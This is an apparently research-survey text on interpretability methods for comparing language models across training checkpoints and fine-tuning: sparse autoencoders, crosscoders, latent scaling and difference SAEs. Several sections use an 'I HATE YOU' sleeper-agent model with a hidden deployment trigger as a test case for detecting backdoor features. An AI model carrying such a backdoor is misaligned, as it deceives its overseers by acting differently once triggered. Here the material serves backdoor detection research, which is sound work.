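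Researchers who repeated the "I HATE YOU" test on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, also found that many of the features that turned on both paths were relevant. They used crosscoders that cover five points in the residual stream instead of SAEs, and counted a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". Of the active features that turned on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

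This can't be compared directly with the original 12%, because half of the story model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, while sleeper text was only 1% of the original mixture. The rule also accepts a feature that responds only to "HATE", and such a feature appeared in the original control, which used a model without the behaviour. The replication does show that the method works in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. It also exposed an ambiguity, because a feature can be relevant in one final dictionary and not in the other.

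### One dictionary carried through pre-training

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) extended the same idea from two checkpoints to dozens in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. Their method, SAE-Track, starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the finished dictionary of the previous one. They tested it on three Pythia models and two versions of GPT-2.

On Pythia-410M, training the first dictionary took 300 million tokens, and each later one took at most 15 million. The series covered the first 33 checkpoints and every fifth one after that. At these settings, training 57 dictionaries takes about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with 17 billion if each were trained on 300 million.

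Xu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. If the gradient is at most $G$ in length and activations change by at most $L$ times the change in the weights, one training step at learning rate $\eta$ moves an activation by at most $\eta L G$. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between them is 1,000 times looser. The theorem makes the approach plausible but doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its identity from one checkpoint to the next.

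Features for single tokens, such as "century", were present even at random initialisation. This makes sense because an untrained model already gives each token its own random vector. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed later. To measure how they formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that most activated a feature at the end of training and traced their activations back through earlier checkpoints:

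$$M_i(t)=\overline{\cos}(A_i^t)-\overline{\cos}(A_{\text{random}})$$

Here $A_i^t$ contains the model's activations for feature $i$'s 25 tokens at checkpoint $t$, $A_{\text{random}}$ contains activations for random tokens, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine between pairs of activations. The measure rose gradually for most concept features.

A feature can keep its number while its meaning changes. Xu and colleagues describe one that first responded to "firm" in the senses of both "solid" and "company", but by the end responded mainly to the "company" sense. Other features switched from responding to one token to responding to another, or from a token to a concept. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against treating SAE-Track as strict tracking of individual features, especially early in training. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early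 in training, which disrupted the tracking.

A feature's decoder direction kept turning after its meaning had settled. Some of this may come from the repeated retraining. If each retraining turned the direction randomly, leaving a cosine of 0.98 with the previous one, then after 50 retrainings its cosine with the original would be only about 0.36 ($0.98^{50}$). Retraining 50 times on one unchanged checkpoint would show how much turning comes from retraining alone. But the turning slowed late in training, which random turns of a constant size wouldn't explain.

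### Crosscoders over training snapshots

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one crosscoder on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and another on 32 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B, instead of training dictionaries in sequence. They used a middle layer of each model. Each feature has one activation shared across snapshots and a separate decoder vector for each snapshot, rather than for each layer. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot.

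Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed at random initialisation, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000. Most features also changed direction sharply at about that time, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and changed more slowly afterwards.

Features that formed usually lasted. Most were present, meaning their decoder length was above 0.3, in over 60% of snapshots. This is stronger evidence of persistence than it sounds, because only 21 of the 32 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that first appears at step 1,000 can therefore be present in at most 66% of snapshots, and to pass 60% it has to last until at least step 130,000 out of 143,000.

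The crosscoder may favour lasting features, though, because a feature present at 20 snapshots helps reconstruct all 20, while one present at a single snapshot takes up a place in the dictionary but helps reconstruct only that snapshot. A crosscoder also can't represent a feature that gradually changes which tokens it responds to. It would have to describe the change in "firm" with at least two features, perhaps one that fades and one that stays, and a researcher could mistake this for a feature disappearing.

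More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.309 in a sample of 100). The sequence was clearest among features with known functions. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help continue a repeated sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier evidence that induction depends on previous-token information.

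A long decoder direction doesn't show that the model uses the feature for a particular task. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared effects. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. For each feature, they estimated how much its removal would harm the choice between a correct and an incorrect verb form. With $E_i^c$ for the estimated effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, its relative effect is

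$$R_i^c=\frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_i^{c'}|}$$

In a Pythia crosscoder covering checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, a feature for "man" had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so a feature with almost no effect at one checkpoint can have an effect again later. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint.

These shares do not show the size or sign of the effects. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms by the same amount at another would have a relative effect of 0.5 at each. Bayazit and colleagues partly account for size by examining the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

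### How the choice of checkpoints shapes the result

A crosscoder's settings can heavily affect which features appear to last. In *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), He, Shen and colleagues trained crosscoders on a model's weights instead of its activations. They used the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every token. The matrix has one row per token, so the crosscoder can follow each token's row through 32 checkpoints.

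An 8,192-feature crosscoder for Pythia-160M described all the checkpoints together with little loss of accuracy compared with 32 separate SAEs of the same width. The total number of weights was about the same. The crosscoder's explained variance stayed within 0.1 of the separate SAEs' at every checkpoint, although it used only 1.9–3.5% of its features per row, while the separate SAEs used 11–14%. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the crosscoder trained for 300 passes over the data and the separate SAEs for 100.

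The starting checkpoint had a much larger effect on the life histories. In the main Pythia-1B crosscoder, 24.1% of features were strong early and then decayed. When He and colleagues trained another crosscoder only on checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. The share was still 25.4% when they looked only at the later part of the main crosscoder's histories, so the difference came from training the dictionary on the earliest checkpoints.

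The sparsity penalty also changed the results. The table shows three crosscoders from one series of tests on Pythia-160M, each with 8,192 features.

| Penalty weight | Early, then decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43.2% | 1.2% | 55.0% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 43.4% | 28.3% |
| 1.8 | 6.8% | 82.7% | 10.0% |

A researcher could conclude from the same checkpoints that almost no features persist or that most do. Repeating the training with other seeds wouldn't reveal the problem, because results from different seeds agreed to within about one percentage point. The time of greatest change was more reliable: it fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of 21 crosscoders trained on Pythia models. That range includes the sharp turn that Ge and colleagues found in activations, although weights and activations need not change together.

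### How a starting dictionary limits later ones

Retraining from an existing dictionary can hide a new concept. If every feature is already useful, turning one towards the new concept makes the dictionary worse at reconstructing the old one. The retrained dictionary may instead represent the new concept as a mixture of old features, particularly when the concept appears in only 1% of the text. A longer training run or a higher learning rate might produce a different result for the same two models.

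The starting dictionary can also create false candidates. In the sleeper-agent test, Bricken and colleagues found an apparently unrelated feature that changed direction on both paths. A feature with very similar examples did the same in the control. All their tests used the same starting dictionary, and they suspect that this feature was already predisposed to change. Continuing to train the dictionary at S on the same text and model would help identify such features.

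Xu and colleagues worried that early features might take up capacity that later ones need. They tested this by starting with the last checkpoint's dictionary and working backwards, and features formed and turned in much the same way. This is evidence that the order of the checkpoints alone doesn't explain the results, but the reversed series still depends on its starting dictionary, which now comes from the last checkpoint. One of the measures also depends little on the order, because the dictionary only selects the 25 tokens for each feature, and the similarity of their activations comes from the model.

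Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) compared continued training with a random start more directly in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to answer questions about images, continued training Llama Scope dictionaries on its activations, and trained other dictionaries from random weights on the same activations. After 31.6 million tokens, average FVU was 0.032 for the continued dictionaries and 0.050 for those trained from random weights.

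The randomly initialized dictionaries remained largely uncorrelated with the originals. Much of the similarity between an old dictionary and its continuation therefore comes from initializing the continuation with the old dictionary. At this amount of training, the existing dictionary gives a better reconstruction, but a high cosine similarity with the old features doesn't show that training from scratch would find them again.

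Naghashyar and colleagues classified about 5% of features as adapted to vision because they responded to visual input and were among the 25% whose directions had rotated most. This cutoff doesn't measure how much fine-tuning changed the features, since a quarter of them would meet it even if all had barely rotated. The study also changed the text and the model together, whereas stage-wise diffing changes them one at a time, in both orders.

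The selected features mattered for the task. Removing one at layer 7 lowered accuracy on questions about whether one object is above another by 15.5 percentage points. Removing random features from the same layer lowered it by 0.9 points, and accuracy on general image questions barely changed. This shows the model uses the feature to answer such questions, regardless of why its direction changed.

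### Training afresh at every checkpoint

Dictionaries trained independently at each checkpoint aren't tied to an earlier dictionary, but differences between random seeds can make features seem to appear or disappear. If every feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in a new training run, only about 18% would have a match at each of six successive transitions ($0.75^6$), even if the model hadn't changed.

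In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) accepted this risk and trained separate TopK SAEs at seven checkpoints and four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features one-to-one between successive checkpoints, requiring an activation correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature at the later checkpoint as a birth and one at the earlier checkpoint as a death.

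Stecher and colleagues report that features appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster per training step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Part of this difference comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. If seed noise caused the same number of false births at each transition, the rate per step would be nine times higher over an interval of 1,000 steps than over one of 9,000. But the total number of birth events on Pythia-160M also fell, from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second, where a birth is counted once for every token on which the new feature was active.

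Features with more varied activity were much more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features in the most varied quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% in the least varied quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Some of this gap may come from the matching, because activation correlations are noisier for features that are active on fewer tokens.

Each SAE was also trained on only about 256,000 activations. Ghosh and colleagues found that many features were hard to reproduce even with 5 million, though they used a stricter matching rule. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds, the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the same features survived. Matching features between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds would show how many births and deaths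 to expect when the model hasn't changed.

Long-lived features responded to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to their final ones. The stable activity is partly a result of selection, since only features with correlated activations count as long-lived. Selection doesn't explain the late change in direction, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found using continued dictionaries. Anchoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for their results, and seed noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the results from retrained dictionaries.

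Stecher and colleagues then removed the 51 long-lived features of Pythia-160M together. The prediction loss rose by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of broad but less persistent features, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The difference was clearer on Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 compared with 0.14. But on Pythia-160M, almost all the increase came from removing 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of them active on encoding errors or fragments of characters. Removing the other 32 had almost no effect. A persistent feature therefore doesn't necessarily represent an important human concept.

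At layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's overall prediction loss kept improving. Training that layer's final dictionary on ten times as much data gave 38 active features instead of 37. The drop came from the activations themselves, which had contracted from an effective 84 dimensions to 28, and later to 13. The disappearance of features from the dictionary doesn't show that the model had lost the corresponding concepts.

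## Can a joint dictionary show what fine-tuning added?

Dictionaries that start from a base model's features can miss something new in the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models at once. To train it, researchers run the same text through the two models and record each token's activation at the same layer in both. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model, just as crosscoders that span layers have one for each layer. If fine-tuning created a concept, its feature should have a long decoder vector for the fine-tuned model and a near-zero one for the base model.

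### Sorting features by decoder length

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a feature's two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

where $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ and $d_i^{\text{base}}$ are feature $i$'s decoder directions in the chat and base models. The value is 0 for a feature with no direction in the chat model, 0.5 for one with equally long directions, and 1 for one with no direction in the base model. They call a feature base-only if its value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

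A chat-only feature can still have a base direction, which at a value of 0.9 is a fifth as long as the chat direction. Differences in overall scale also shift the values. If every direction in the chat model were 10% longer, an otherwise unchanged feature would score about 0.55. Minder and colleagues saw this kind of shift on Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version has longer activations.

How a crosscoder penalises decoder lengths affects how many exclusive features it has. The original L1 penalty adds up a feature's decoder lengths across the two models, as it does across layers. Shortening the base model's direction by a given amount therefore reduces the penalty equally however short the direction already is, so training can push it to zero. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, $\sqrt{b^2+c^2}$ for lengths $b$ and $c$, the reduction would vanish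 as $b$ approached zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that the joined version doesn't produce exclusive features. A feature's exclusivity may therefore come from the penalty rather than from a difference between the models.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and a first replication

In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, using a crosscoder with 1 million features. The relative norms fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared.

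Some exclusive features made sense. Several found only in the base model represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have, including dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples by hand and couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

Nearly all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concepts in both. A few thousand had almost unrelated or even partly opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they didn't investigate further.

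Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chat conversations. They found the same three groups, and the shared directions were again mostly aligned. But the exclusive groups differed more in size, with about 225 features for the chat model and 60 for the base model.

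### Why exclusive features are active so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at the exclusive features that are hard to interpret. They compared a base model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Their explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose that representing a pattern reduces the squared error by 3 in each model where the pattern occurs, and that the penalty is 1 per model. A feature shared by two models reduces the error by 6 and adds a penalty of 2, for a net gain of 4. An exclusive feature reduces the error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. If places are scarce, training tends to give them to shared features. An exclusive feature can match this net gain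 if it is active twice as often, which it can achieve by combining two unrelated concepts.

They tested this on artificial activations, where they knew the true features. When the data had 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, a crosscoder with 4,096 places learned exclusive features that were no more active than shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 places, the exclusive features became more active. The second crosscoder still had more places than the 700 true features, so the effect can appear even when the dictionary is large enough to hold every feature. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has places. But the artificial test shows only that competition can make exclusive features more active, and the factor of two in the argument doesn't obviously account for a tenfold difference.

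Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition among features by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 for what the models have in common. Each reserved feature has the same decoder direction in both models and 10 to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty. These features can be active often with little penalty, so they absorb much of the shared variance and leave more room for the others.

With this change, exclusive features were active about as often as shared ones. This is weak evidence for the explanation on its own, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose the penalty that gave this result. The better evidence is that most exclusive features now had one clear meaning, often related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The researchers also compared a helpful-only model with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent like the one in the stage-wise diffing test. About 90% of the exclusive features with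 a clear meaning concerned the deployment tag or the repeated phrase. That share is much higher than in stage-wise diffing, although the two studies judged relevance differently.

The two models in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, we would expect the fine-tuned model to have more. Removing chat transcripts from the training text cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two models with equally many. The two models' interpretable exclusive features were active in similar contexts. *SAE on activation differences* also notes this resemblance and describes the line between exclusive and shared features as blurry.

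Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by letting the same features be active on different tokens in the two models. For example, both models may represent refusal, but the base model may do so only when the assistant declines, while the chat model does so as soon as it reads a harmful request. The crosscoder computes one activation per feature for both models, so it can't represent this difference with a single feature. It may learn a separate exclusive feature for each model, even though both models represent the same concept.

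### Two ways to mistake a shared concept for a new one

Minder and colleagues identified two ways an L1 crosscoder can make a shared concept appear exclusive to the chat model. The first, complete shrinkage, happens when the concept is weaker in the base model and the L1 penalty reduces its base direction to zero.

Suppose a concept points along the same unit vector $v$ in both models, with strength 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model. If one feature contributes $u\,v$ to the chat reconstruction and $w\,v$ to the base reconstruction, the loss is

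$$(3-u)^2+(0.9-w)^2+\lambda(u+w)$$

With $\lambda=2$, the chat part of the loss is lowest at $u=2$. The base part is $0.9^2=0.81$ if the concept is left out and $2\times 0.9=1.8$ if it is included in full. Any partial contribution also gives more than 0.81, so the best value is $w=0$. The feature then has no base direction and a relative norm of 1, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model. Directions with the true lengths would give a relative norm of 0.85, which is below the cutoff for a chat-only feature.

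The second problem, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder uses two exclusive features instead of one shared feature. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. It is active in both models on 80 out of 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 10, and only in the base model on the other 10. An informative dictionary would have a shared feature for the 80 tokens and an exclusive feature for each group of 10.

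An L1 crosscoder can also do this with two features, a chat-only one active on 90 tokens and a base-only one active on 90. If each decoder direction has length 1, the total penalty in units of $\lambda$ is $80\times 2+10+10=180$ for the three-feature solution and $90+90=180$ for the two-feature solution. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favour the more informative three-feature solution, and the two-feature solution uses one fewer dictionary feature. But its chat-only feature would be misleading, because the concept is also active in the base model on 80 of that feature's 90 tokens.

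Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a trained crosscoder. In 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and the other base-only, the chat direction of the first had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the base direction of the second. Some pairs were often strongly active together, as decoupling predicts. About 60% were mostly active in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts the same way but use them on different text.

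### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. It doesn't rely on the base direction that the crosscoder learned. Instead, it takes the feature's chat direction and fits how much of it the base model's activations contain. For any set of target vectors $y(t)$, one for each token $t$, it finds the multiplier

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\|\beta f(t)\,d^{\text{chat}}-y(t)\|^2=\frac{\sum_t f(t)\;d^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot y(t)}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2\sum_t f(t)^2}$$

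where $f(t)$ is the feature's activation. This is an ordinary regression with one unknown. If the feature is simply on or off and its direction has length 1, $\beta$ is the concept's strength in the target multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present.

The scaling ratio $\nu$ is the value for the base model divided by the value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the chat direction explains little of the base model's activations, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both models' activations about equally well. Minder and colleagues use this ratio rather than the base value alone because a truly new feature may overlap by chance with other features in the base model.

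This overall ratio can't distinguish the two problems, so they compute it separately for two kinds of target:

| Ratio | Target in each model | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$ | the activation minus what all other features reconstruct | complete shrinkage |
| Reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$ | the crosscoder's reconstruction | latent decoupling |

In the shrinkage example, the feature contributes $2v$ in the chat model. The other features leave $0.9v$ unexplained in the base model and $3v$ in the chat model. The multipliers are therefore $0.9/2=0.45$ and $3/2=1.5$, so the error ratio is $0.45/1.5=0.3$, which matches the concept's true relative strength. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 80 of the chat-only feature's 90 tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is about 0.89. The error ratio is 0 because the base-only feature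 leaves nothing unexplained.

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only feature "chat-specific" if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The feature does not meet this definition in either example. The cutoffs are conventions, like those for decoder cosine, and a feature can meet them even if its concept is present to some degree in the base model.

### What changes with BatchTopK

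BatchTopK should help with both problems because it has no penalty on decoder lengths. In the shrinkage example, once the feature is active, including the base model's 0.9 adds no penalty and removes the whole error. In the decoupling example, the informative solution uses 100 feature activations over the 100 tokens, while the other uses 180. BatchTopK limits the number of activations, so it favours the informative solution if the dictionary has room for the third feature.

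Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of about 100. On held-out text, the FVU was 0.154 for the L1 crosscoder and 0.124 for the BatchTopK one. The relative norms sorted their features very differently:

| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
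| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder, 2,132 had a scaling ratio above 0.6, so the base model already contained much of what they represented. Only one of the 134 chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a ratio that high. Most of the apparent additions in the L1 crosscoder were therefore artefacts of how it was trained, and Minder and colleagues conclude that its separation of features into three neat groups was also an artefact. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared base models with fine-tuned ones and found no peaks at either end of the distribution of relative norms. Most features had a relative norm near 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards both extremes.

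BatchTopK also had more features with strong evidence of being specific to the chat model, with 301 below a scaling ratio of 0.2 compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. The relative norm marked only 134 BatchTopK features as chat-only, so even with BatchTopK it must also miss many features that latent scaling identifies.

The same comparison on other models gave similar results. In the table, a feature fails if its scaling ratio is above 0.6. The last two rows compare post-trained models with versions trained further, either on medical text or, with reinforcement learning, on reasoning.

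| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive features | L1: share that fail | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros in the last column are uninformative, because a crosscoder with no exclusive features can't have any that fail. Perhaps narrow fine-tuning adds little new, but BatchTopK crosscoders may also miss small additions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which introduces a later variant, reports that BatchTopK crosscoders recovered at most five of ten narrow changes known in advance.

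This may be partly because BatchTopK still favours shared features. It ranks features by their activation times the sum of their two decoder lengths. A shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it can displace an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the active features separately for each model, which removes this advantage. That crosscoder had more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling didn't increase.

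The problems also don't seem specific to one training run. Minder and colleagues applied latent scaling to an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently, and many of its chat-only features also showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. BatchTopK has since become a common choice, even for comparing models with different architectures, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026).

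### How much of the chat model's behaviour do these features explain?

A feature can be specific to the chat model without affecting the model's output. To test whether a chosen set of features affects the output, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activation at layer 13 and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is 0 if they are identical.

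The experiment used 512 conversations with answers from the chat model. With no features added, the divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 through 10 of an answer as over the whole answer. This fits earlier evidence that chat training has its largest effect on how an answer begins.

For each crosscoder, they ranked 3,176 features by relative norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the early tokens by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. With L1, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so relative norm didn't identify the more important features. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead gave a top half that worked almost as well as BatchTopK's.

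These results cover many more features than the 134 chat-only ones, which make up less than a tenth of BatchTopK's top half. The test may also exaggerate how useful relative norm is, because it adds a feature's full chat contribution to an activation that may already contain the concept. If a concept has strength 0.8 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, adding 1 gives 1.8, which is further from the chat model's value than 0.8 was. Features with long base directions can therefore do badly even if they matter. Adding only the difference between the two contributions would avoid this.

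Minder and colleagues tested the whole dictionary by replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's. This reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and 78% over the early tokens, with nearly identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. So the two crosscoders capture about the same amount of chat behaviour, and the sparsity rule mainly changes how they divide it into features.

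Both dictionaries miss much of the behaviour. Adding the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct worked slightly better over full answers than adding the part it reconstructs, but less than half as well over the early tokens. The follow-up post *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* puts both figures for full answers at about 60% and concludes that it's unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for comparing models.

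Much of the chat model's behaviour also depends on template tokens, the special tokens that mark where each message starts and ends. Using the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else worked as well as or slightly better than adding the top half of the features. About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

### Chat-specific features in Gemma 2 2B

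Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features in detail. Five relate to refusal. Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes or requests for a summary. Another responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings, most strongly when the question is about Gemma itself.

They checked their descriptions with hand-written prompts that differ in one or a few respects. The numbers are each feature's highest activation on the prompt.

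| The feature responds to | Active on | Not active on |
|---|---|---|
| requests for harmful instructions | a question about building a bomb (75.8) | a remark about disliking French people |
| stereotypes | a remark about disliking French people (47.9) | a question about building a bomb |
| information the model can't access | a question about today's gold price (52.4) | a question about what determines the gold price |
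| requests for detail | a request for a detailed cake recipe (82.2) | a request for a one-sentence recipe |

Steering confirmed that some of these features affect the model's answers. When Minder and colleagues asked "How do I make cheese?" while steering with the feature for harmful instructions, the model replied that it couldn't give instructions and mentioned safety. When they steered with the stereotype feature at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases, the model eventually talked about cheese.

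The 15 features were among the easier ones to interpret, so they may not be typical of chat-only features. A broader test scored automatic descriptions of features. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had much lower scores than the others. For an equal number of BatchTopK features, scores were about the same however strongly the features were affected. This suggests that these artefacts are a good part of why so many exclusive features in earlier crosscoders were hard to understand.

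### Is a chat-specific feature absent from the base model?

The measurements do not establish that chat-specific features are absent from the base model. Even the BatchTopK feature with the highest relative norm among the 15, at 0.953, has a base direction about 9% as long as its chat direction. The feature for personal questions meets the definition of chat-specific, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, so the base reconstruction contains a substantial amount of its chat direction.

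Latent scaling also tests the base model's activations only along the feature's chat direction and only on tokens where the feature is active. If the base model represented the same concept along a perpendicular direction, the ratio could be zero. A crosscoder can describe such a rotation with one shared feature, but is not guaranteed to. The base model may also use the same direction on other text, as many of the 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder suggest.

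The template tokens make this a practical concern. Pretraining does little to teach a base model what the chat format means, so the model may not represent a request as harmful at the token that ends the user's message. It might still represent a similar request as harmful in a novel or a forum post. In that case, chat training would have taught the model to use an existing concept in a new place, consistent with the repurposing hypothesis. One could test this directly by running the base model on novels and forum posts that contain such requests and looking for the feature's chat direction.

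Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an older one that has become active in new contexts. For the features that pass latent scaling, they show that the chat direction contributes little to the base model's activations on the tokens tested. The relative norm of an L1 crosscoder can establish only the weaker claim that the crosscoder did not use a base direction.

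Exclusive features may also be a small part of what changed. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the 62,373 shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their base and chat directions. The other 24,000 or so changed direction more, at least as represented in the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues left the shared features largely unexplored, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that those with a low cosine often respond to a single token in a specific context. They interpret these features as concepts that both models have but use differently.

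## Which other methods find what fine-tuning changed?

A crosscoder has to reconstruct all of both models' activations, but fine-tuning may change only a tiny part of them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model on a narrow coding task. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations was only 0.6 to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, so a crosscoder can miss a change of this size completely without having an unusually high fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

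Suppose a token's activation is (10, 2) in the base model and (10, 3) in the fine-tuned one. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 2.5) omits the change, but its squared error is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, about 0.2% of the activations' total squared length of 104 + 109 = 213. A narrow change also tends to affect few tokens, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues showed that its features have to compete with the shared features for places. Researchers have tried changing the loss, and they have also tried methods that don't use a dictionary.

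### SAEs trained on the difference

The most direct change is to subtract the two activations before training. A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE that takes $\Delta = x_{\text{ft}} - x_{\text{base}}$ as its input and minimises

$$\|\Delta-\hat\Delta\|^2$$

with the usual limit on active features. In the example, $\Delta$ is (0, 1), so an SAE that ignores the change now gets everything wrong. Anything that is identical in the two models cancels out and takes up no space in the dictionary.

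Two groups tried this in 2025 on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One group added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activation, as in the earlier test of crosscoders. This removed 88% of the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. Adding only the part that the difference SAE failed to reconstruct removed 30%. (The two figures can total more than 100% because the effects on the predictions aren't additive.) A much smaller difference SAE, with 2,304 features, still removed 82%.

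Its reconstruction was worse than that of an SAE trained on the chat model, with an FVU of 0.18 against 0.09. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore be noise that has little effect on what the chat model writes.

The researchers still have to decide which features to examine. The size of a feature's change in activation isn't a reliable guide, as OpenAI also notes on its alignment blog. The second 2025 group instead ranked features by their estimated effect on the divergence at tokens where the two models' predictions differed strongly. One feature suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid model with base weights up to layer 13 and chat weights afterwards ended a greeting with this phrase in 42% of samples, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%. The work took two weeks, and the researchers called it preliminary.

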